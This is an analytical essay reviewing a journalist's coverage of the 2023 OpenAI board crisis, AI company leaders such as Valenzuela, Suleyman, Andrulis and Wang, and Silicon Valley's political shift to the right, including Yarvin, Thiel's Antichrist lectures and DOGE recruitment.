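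The vote count weakens Khosla's theory. Toner and McCauley cast only two of the four votes needed to fire Altman. The other two came from Sutskever, who had no clear connection with EA, and Adam D'Angelo, who kept his seat after Altman returned. Toner wrote later that month that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, not a wish to slow OpenAI's work. She had been accused of extremism and so had a motive to say this, but OpenAI's new board had no reason to protect her. In March 2024, when it announced the results of a law firm's review, it attributed the firing to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

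That review is weaker evidence than it looks. The law firm produced no written report, and the new directors who oversaw the review had joined the board after close consultation with Altman. Some people who took part thought the review was set up to clear him.

The EA explanation was also useful to Altman's side. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation that Chris Lehane, Altman's publicity adviser, insisted that rogue effective altruists had staged a coup. Similar ideas were already circulating among Altman's friends. Keach Hagey's biography *The Optimist* (2025) opens with a dinner in Los Angeles that month at which Thiel warned Altman about an apocalyptic strain of thinking about AI, according to the notes on the book in Pedro Doria's wiki.

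Still, the directors' worries about AI probably affected how seriously they took Altman's conduct. Several of the statements they distrusted concerned safety reviews, and a director who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone will take a false statement about such a review much more seriously than one who sees OpenAI as an ordinary software company. Toner reportedly told executives during the crisis that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Few investors would accept that, but it followed from OpenAI's founding documents, which put the mission ahead of the business, so someone could believe it without knowing anything about effective altruism.

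### What later accounts confirmed and corrected

The first full accounts emphasized ideology more. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote in *The Atlantic* that November about a struggle inside OpenAI over whether to bring products to market or proceed cautiously. Willison thought their reporting strongly supported the theory that this struggle caused the firing. In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao still described the ideological split but also reported that Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, each told directors they did not trust Altman to lead the company to artificial general intelligence.

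Hagey's account is more specific about the board's complaints. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises it as a story of conflicts, accusations and shifting alliances. In late 2022, Altman told directors that a safety panel had approved several new features of GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that the most controversial ones had no approval. Directors also learned that Altman personally owned OpenAI's start-up fund. In autumn 2023, after Toner co-wrote a paper that Altman considered unfair to OpenAI, he tried to get her off the board and gave a colleague the impression that McCauley agreed, though McCauley had not said so.

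Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people and obtained the memos Sutskever had compiled for the outside directors, about 70 pages of messages and personnel documents with commentary. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". They found no single decisive document. Altman disputes some of the incidents and says he doesn't remember others. Some of his accusers, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, now run competing companies. The AI blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, found the account of the firing consistent with earlier reporting, though it fits badly with Altman's claim that he was ready to accept his dismissal until others fought back. Farrow and Marantz report that he flew home that day and set up what he called a "government-in-exile".

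The best evidence for the board's stated reason came from court. In a deposition shown in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Sutskever's memos describe what appears to be the same incident, involving GPT-4 Turbo. When Murati checked with the company's general counsel at the time, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". This evidence is stronger than an anonymous friend's account because it combines sworn testimony with a message written before anyone was fired. OpenAI has called the matter "not a big deal".

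The jury rejected Musk's claims later that month, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The lawsuit was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman had been honest with the board.

Altman's lack of candour doesn't show that firing him was wise, either. Murati stands by what she told the directors, but she also helped to bring him back. She said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if he hadn't returned, according to iFeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on her remarks. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind.

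Black's emphasis on Altman's network looks well judged after all this, because the friendships that featured prominently in her profile turned out to be more powerful than the directors' legal authority. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says Airbnb's CEO and a 'legendary' VC saved OpenAI* that Altman credited the Airbnb co-founder Brian Chesky and the investor Ron Conway with saving the company. Altman also exchanged texts with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about who should sit on the new board.

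Altman's preoccupation with death and disaster has mattered much less. The later investigations focus on whether he tells the truth, and the profile came out before the documents and testimony about that. The dispute over GPT-4's safety approvals was several months old by then but still confined to the company and its board.

Altman's departure from the start-up incubator Y Combinator was an earlier warning sign. The Hustle, citing Insider, said only that OpenAI had been his full-time focus since 2019. The *Washington Post* reported during the week of the firing that his mentor, Paul Graham, had asked him to leave. Graham has said publicly that he only wanted Altman to choose between the two jobs, but Farrow and Marantz reported that Graham told colleagues, "Sam had been lying to us all the time." People may have been unwilling to say such things to a reporter in early 2023. Farrow said on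 Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth* that they have since become much more willing to discuss Altman's honesty openly.

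## 2023 to 2025: AI companies and the tech right at The Information

At The Information, Black wrote about AI companies and about the beliefs and politics of the industry's investors. Most of these features are paywalled after their opening scenes.

### AI companies

One of Black's first pieces at The Information, in August 2023, was an interview with Cristóbal Valenzuela, the head of Runway, a New York company whose software generates video. Investors had just tripled Runway's valuation in five months, to $1.5 billion. The headline on *'Not Everyone Is Trying to Build God'* (2023) presented Valenzuela as trying to dampen "doomerism", slang for the expectation that AI will end in catastrophe. When Black asked who in technology inspired him most, he named a Chilean poet, Nicanor Parra. Black wrote that software that might soon produce realistic scenes at the press of a button had much more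 disruptive power than a poem.

Valenzuela has since told Fortune (2025) that the largest AI companies were "very obsessed with simulating the human mind", which he thought might be the wrong approach, and that Runway wanted to simulate the physical world. He has also said that regulation will "stifle" innovation, according to *'What's Ethical AI?'* in The Ankler, a Hollywood trade publication. As a maker of film tools, Runway can fairly object to being grouped with laboratories that want to build superhuman minds. But its different goal doesn't make those laboratories safer, and products like Runway's produce fabricated video, one of the harms Black worried about most in 2023. Valenzuela is now Runway's co-chief executive, according to *Cristóbal Valenzuela*, a profile by NYU Tisch, where he studied.

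In 2024 Black wrote *Behind the Marriage of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman, a Bid for Redemption*. Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, had left his start-up, Inflection, that March to run Microsoft's consumer AI business. Almost all his staff went with him, and Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection $650 million for access to its models, according to Time. In effect, Microsoft got the people and the technology without buying the company, which makes such a deal harder for competition regulators to block.

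Suleyman now promotes what he calls "humanist superintelligence", meaning very powerful AI with explicit ethical limits. *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman*, a profile in the Indian magazine *Open*, describes a willingness to stop if humanity is at risk as part of the challenge he faces. Such a commitment is hard to judge while other companies are ahead, because a company that is behind has much less to give up by stopping. Holmes reported in *Microsoft's AI Guru Wants Independence From OpenAI* that Suleyman was making slow progress in reducing Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI's models. He was still Microsoft's AI chief in late 2026.

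Black's *How the World Plans to Stop American AI Domination*, also from 2024, covers other countries' reliance on American companies. It opens with Jonas Andrulis, then chief executive of the German start-up Aleph Alpha, which he and his co-founders had created partly to keep Europe from falling behind. Before ChatGPT came out, they had raised more than $33 million and released a model that could handle both images and text. "All hell broke loose, and people kept raising billions," Andrulis told Black, and he concluded that his company had to speed up.

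AI safety researchers worry about this reaction because a company that fears being left behind has a reason to cut back on testing. Andrulis didn't say that Aleph Alpha had done so, and his company was never close to building the most dangerous systems. His concern about government was sovereignty. In September 2024, Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build large general-purpose models and focused on helping governments and companies use AI.

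Other countries have since found a cheaper option. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) explains the appeal of Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own servers. A foreign supplier can't switch off a downloaded model, though users still need chips and may depend on the same supplier for the next version. The Trump administration wants America to offer leading open models too. According to the Atlantic Council, it also announced a programme in 2026 to combine partner countries' leading AI companies with American technology. That may help those companies grow, but it won't give their governments the independence Andrulis wanted.

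Black's last major AI feature for the site was *Government Deals and a Palace Dinner*, written with Sylvia Varnham O'Regan in March 2025. It was about Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old chief executive of Scale AI, which fine-tunes and tests models for companies and the US government. The organisers of that February's AI summit in Paris added him to the programme a day before it began. At a closed session that required security clearance, he called partnerships between business and government "the future of AI". That evening he was one of the few guests to speak at a dinner that President Macron hosted for about 150 people, according to someone who was there. He talked about growing up in Los Alamos, where scientists built the first atomic bomb, and about AI's growing role in defence.

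Semafor had already profiled Wang in June 2023 as Washington's "AI whisperer". By then, Scale had received an estimated $60 million in government contracts. Black and O'Regan later reported how he was using his influence under Trump, whose administration he wanted as a partner.

Wang acknowledged the dangers of AI but treated them largely as a matter of national security. In the same month as the feature, he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The paper argues that a country trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this threat could deter everyone from trying. Wang's view gives governments a strong reason to control dangerous technology, but also a reason to move quickly, and Scale stood to make money if they did.

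Three months later, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale and hired Wang for its new "superintelligence" group, a deal that earned him more than $5 billion in cash and equity, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Scale's 'AI Whisperer' Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025). Fortune (2025) compared the arrangement with Microsoft's deal for Suleyman. Wang is now Meta's AI chief.

### Belief and politics

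Black's other main subject was the tech right, the founders and investors who moved towards Donald Trump and the American right in the 2020s. Her features in this period included *The Elon Musk Investors With Dreams of a New Social Order*, *The Ben Horowitz Paradox* and *As DOGE Shakeup Looms, a Thiel Protégé Looks to Disrupt U.S. Health Department*.

In late 2023 Black wrote about "All-In", a podcast hosted by the investors Jason Calacanis, David Friedberg, Chamath Palihapitiya and David Sacks. Her editor, Jon Steinberg, described in The Information's weekend newsletter how the hosts had refused to be interviewed. He had asked Calacanis for a profile in August 2022 and was told that the podcast would "speak for itself". A week later the hosts discussed reporters' requests on air, and Sacks predicted "a hit piece". They gave Black much the same answer more than a year later. After several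 weeks of reporting, she offered them a chance to answer negative comments and correct facts, and Calacanis replied with two poop emojis and Palihapitiya with one.

The emojis did not correct anything in Black's reporting, but the refusal left her without the hosts' own account of their motives. She relied partly on an unnamed person familiar with the show's production, who said that the hosts used it to win business, find deals and make their names. A follow-up article, *The 'All-In' Hosts Make the Leap from Investors to Influencers*, argued that the show had let them regain control of their message from a critical press and had "arguably" distracted people from a poor couple of years in their investing jobs. Steinberg maintained that the feature was not a hit piece and praised the podcast as interesting and entertaining, though as Black's editor he was not a neutral judge of her fairness.

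Self-promotion was a plausible motive, but the podcast soon brought the hosts political influence too. In December 2024, Trump chose Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The following July, the *Wall Street Journal* article *Silicon Valley's Favorite Podcast Is Now Hot in Washington Too* (Sayre and Simonetti, 2025) described the hosts' visit to the White House to talk to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Friedberg called it "one of the best days of my life". Sacks has used his position to oppose much AI regulation, and has accused Anthropic of stoking fear to get rules that suit it. In 2026, Black wrote a *Vanity Fair* feature about TBPN, another of the industry's favourite podcasts.

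After Musk, her best-known subject on this beat is probably Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and blogger who wants to replace American democracy with a monarchy. She wrote about him in summer 2024 in *The Far-Right Guru Who Has Befriended Silicon Valley's Extreme Factions*. He had asked guests at a poetry reading in Palo Alto to wear "cocktail attire for the new regime". He has called himself and his friends "dark elves" who must rescue the ignorant "hobbits", his term for most Americans.

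Black reported that Yarvin had influenced JD Vance, by then Trump's running mate, and the billionaire investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. Her evidence included investments by Thiel's Founders Fund and by Andreessen Horowitz in Urbit, Yarvin's project to rebuild the internet around personal servers. However, people can back a software start-up without sharing its founder's views on monarchy. A 2021 podcast interview with Vance is better evidence. In it, he cited Yarvin by name while arguing that Trump, if re-elected, should fire every mid-level bureaucrat and replace them with "our people". But American conservatives had wanted to cut the federal bureaucracy for decades, so Yarvin may have given Vance a bolder version of an idea he would have held anyway.

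Soon afterwards Black published *Why Women in Tech Are Sounding an Alarm*. According to its subheading, "AI mania" was encouraging the industry to return to its "bro-tastic past". Black began with the closure of Girls in Tech, a nonprofit that trained and mentored women. Its co-founder, Adriana Gascoigne, said that donors had turned to health causes in the pandemic and then to racial justice, which cost the group about half its funding. A near-recession in technology followed, and by June 2024 the group had less than $500,000 left. None of these problems involved AI, so the closure is weak evidence for the subheading's claim. The newsletter Links I Would Gchat You, which quoted the subheading in its own piece on the subject, also noted that women seemed to have made small gains in junior and mid-level jobs.

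### Christianity and the Antichrist

Near the end of 2024, Black attended a service at Epic Church in San Francisco, which had just opened a $12 million space near the headquarters of Pinterest and Airbnb. Nearly 1,000 people attended every Sunday. In *The Antichrist and the New Apostles*, she wrote that her hosts were Trae Stephens, a partner at Founders Fund and co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, and his wife, Michelle, an executive at a healthcare start-up. Michelle Stephens told her that people think of church as a place for the poor, but that "the highly rich and famous are just as much in need".

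The people she quotes in these scenes are named and speak for themselves, so their accounts are easier to assess than those of her anonymous sources on Musk. But their accounts can't establish the claim in the article's subheading that many people in technology have become devout. One growing church could be drawing people who were already Christian.

Later reporters questioned whether the new religiosity was sincere. The *New York Times* found in February 2025 that some Christian thinkers suspected it was self-serving, according to an extract on TaxProf Blog (2025). An entrepreneur quoted in the magazine feature *Christianity Was "Borderline Illegal" in Silicon Valley. Now It's the New Religion* (2025) said, "There are people that are leveraging Christianity to get closer to Peter Thiel." Some people surely do this, since Thiel's money and contacts are valuable, but nobody has shown that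 they are typical.

Thiel's religious ideas matter for AI because he has connected them to regulation. In lectures in 2025 he argued that the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect before the end of the world, could take power by promising safety. His argument is roughly that people terrified of nuclear war, climate change or AI would accept a world government strong enough to prevent the catastrophe, and that this government would become a tyranny nobody can escape. Thiel named the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk, as the sort of people he had in mind.

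Fortune (2026) called this political theology and pointed out that Thiel had opposed such regulation for decades on economic and political grounds. The religious version of his argument helps unite libertarian founders with conservative Christians. Joe Lonsdale, who has known Thiel for almost 25 years, defended him in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, partly by citing his early bets on Facebook and Trump. A good investment record is a reason to listen to someone, but it is little evidence about whether AI rules lead to tyranny.

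The fear of a permanent global dictatorship is reasonable, and people who work on AI safety share it. Thiel's argument is much weaker against existing and proposed policies. The European Union's AI Act and outside audits of AI companies are far from world government, and legislators can repeal them. He also needs to explain how countries would handle AI if it were as dangerous as Yudkowsky thinks, because refusing to cooperate for fear of the Antichrist would not reduce the danger.

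### Recruiting for DOGE

Around New Year 2025, Black reported how the Department of Government Efficiency, Musk's cost-cutting group, was recruiting before Trump took office. *Inside the DOGE Recruitment Drive* quotes messages from private WhatsApp and Signal groups. Shahed Khan, a co-founder of the video-messaging company Loom, asked one prospect, "Can you commit to 80+ hrs a week in DC for 6 months?" Luke Farritor, a 22-year-old programmer who had helped read the charred Vesuvius scrolls, told former recipients of Thiel's fellowship that DOGE needed engineers to help cut $2 trillion.

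This is some of Black's strongest evidence from the period because it is written messages from named people. She reported it a few weeks before Farritor became one of the young engineers working inside federal agencies. Other reporters then struggled to learn who was on the team, and ProPublica built a public tracker because the White House disclosed little and some staff tried to hide their roles.

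The target in Farritor's message was never realistic. The federal government spent about $6.8 trillion in the 2024 financial year, and only about $1.8 trillion of that was discretionary spending, the part that Congress sets each year. Even if DOGE had cut all of it, including the armed forces, it would have missed a $2 trillion annual target. DOGE claimed a little over $200 billion in savings, and reporters found serious errors in its tally. In *The Boys of DOGE*, Lake (2025) defended the recruits by noting that people in their twenties had helped to lead a revolution in Washington before. That is a fair answer to jokes about their age, but it doesn't address the more serious objection that they had access to sensitive systems with little public accountability.

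### Did the media miss the tech right?

Three days after Trump won the 2024 election, Black published *How the Media Missed the Rise of the New Tech Right* (2024), which comes closer to a general argument than any of her other known work. She wrote that as late as 2022 the press had "misunderstood—and underestimated" Musk. Her example was the tip about his children, which had led her to pronatalism. Two years later, Vance had taken up the subject on the campaign trail. She had nearly dropped the tip, so her criticism also applies to her own first instinct.

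Some of the media had noticed, however. An April article in The Intercept (2022) discussed Thiel, the "New Right" and the role of billionaires' money. The Nation's *The Reactionary Prophet of Silicon Valley* covered Yarvin's influence before that year's midterm elections and cited a long article by Andrew Prokop at Vox. Her complaint is more convincing about reporters who covered technology as a business and treated their subjects' politics as secondary. The New Republic's *Elon Musk Has Always Been Like This. So Has Silicon Valley* disputes the word "new" and traces the story back to the dot-com boom of the 1990s.

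People in the industry tell it differently. In *The Techlash That Never Happened*, the investor and podcaster Erik Torenberg argued that the public never turned against technology. He called the conflict "really a fight between media and tech" and said it began when the industry grew powerful and journalists started to associate it with Trump's victory instead of Obama's. If he is right, reporters helped create the movement they later said they had missed. That would explain the "All-In" hosts' contempt for Black's questions quite well, but hostile coverage alone seems a weak reason to change parties.

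The better reply is that Democratic policy drove these people away. The Argument attributes versions of this account to the writers Jasmine Sun, Kelsey Piper and Noah Smith, but disputes it. On this view, Silicon Valley was socially liberal but disliked government interference, and the Biden administration's antitrust campaign alienated it. Andreessen and Horowitz gave similar reasons when they backed Trump on their firm's podcast in July 2024, objecting to his opponents' policies on cryptocurrency and AI and to a proposed tax on unrealised investment gains.

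Self-interest explains the timing better than Black's emphasis on belief does. Yarvin had been blogging since 2007, but most of the prominent defections came after 2020, when the policies changed. Still, self-interest doesn't explain everything. People can oppose a tax without taking up pronatalism or talk of the Antichrist, and Thiel backed Trump in 2016, well before Biden's regulators took office. Most likely, a few people with long-standing convictions were joined by many more whose interests had changed, and Black's reporting is most useful on the first group.

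Other writers now cover this subject extensively. Jacobin's *Silicon Valley Is Drifting Farther and Farther Right* (2026) examines the industry's well-funded right-wing writers. In Democracy Now!'s interview *The Nerd Reich* (2026), Gil Durán discusses his book, which traces the Trump administration's ideas through Vance and Thiel to Yarvin.

They disagree with some other observers about how much the movement has achieved. Smith (2025), in *The Tech Right is not succeeding*, argued that technologists had again proved clumsy at politics. This describes DOGE well, since Musk left it in May 2025 with the federal budget largely intact, but it fits AI policy less well. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety within hours of taking office, and in December 2025 he ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws, as Sacks and many of the industry's investors had wanted.
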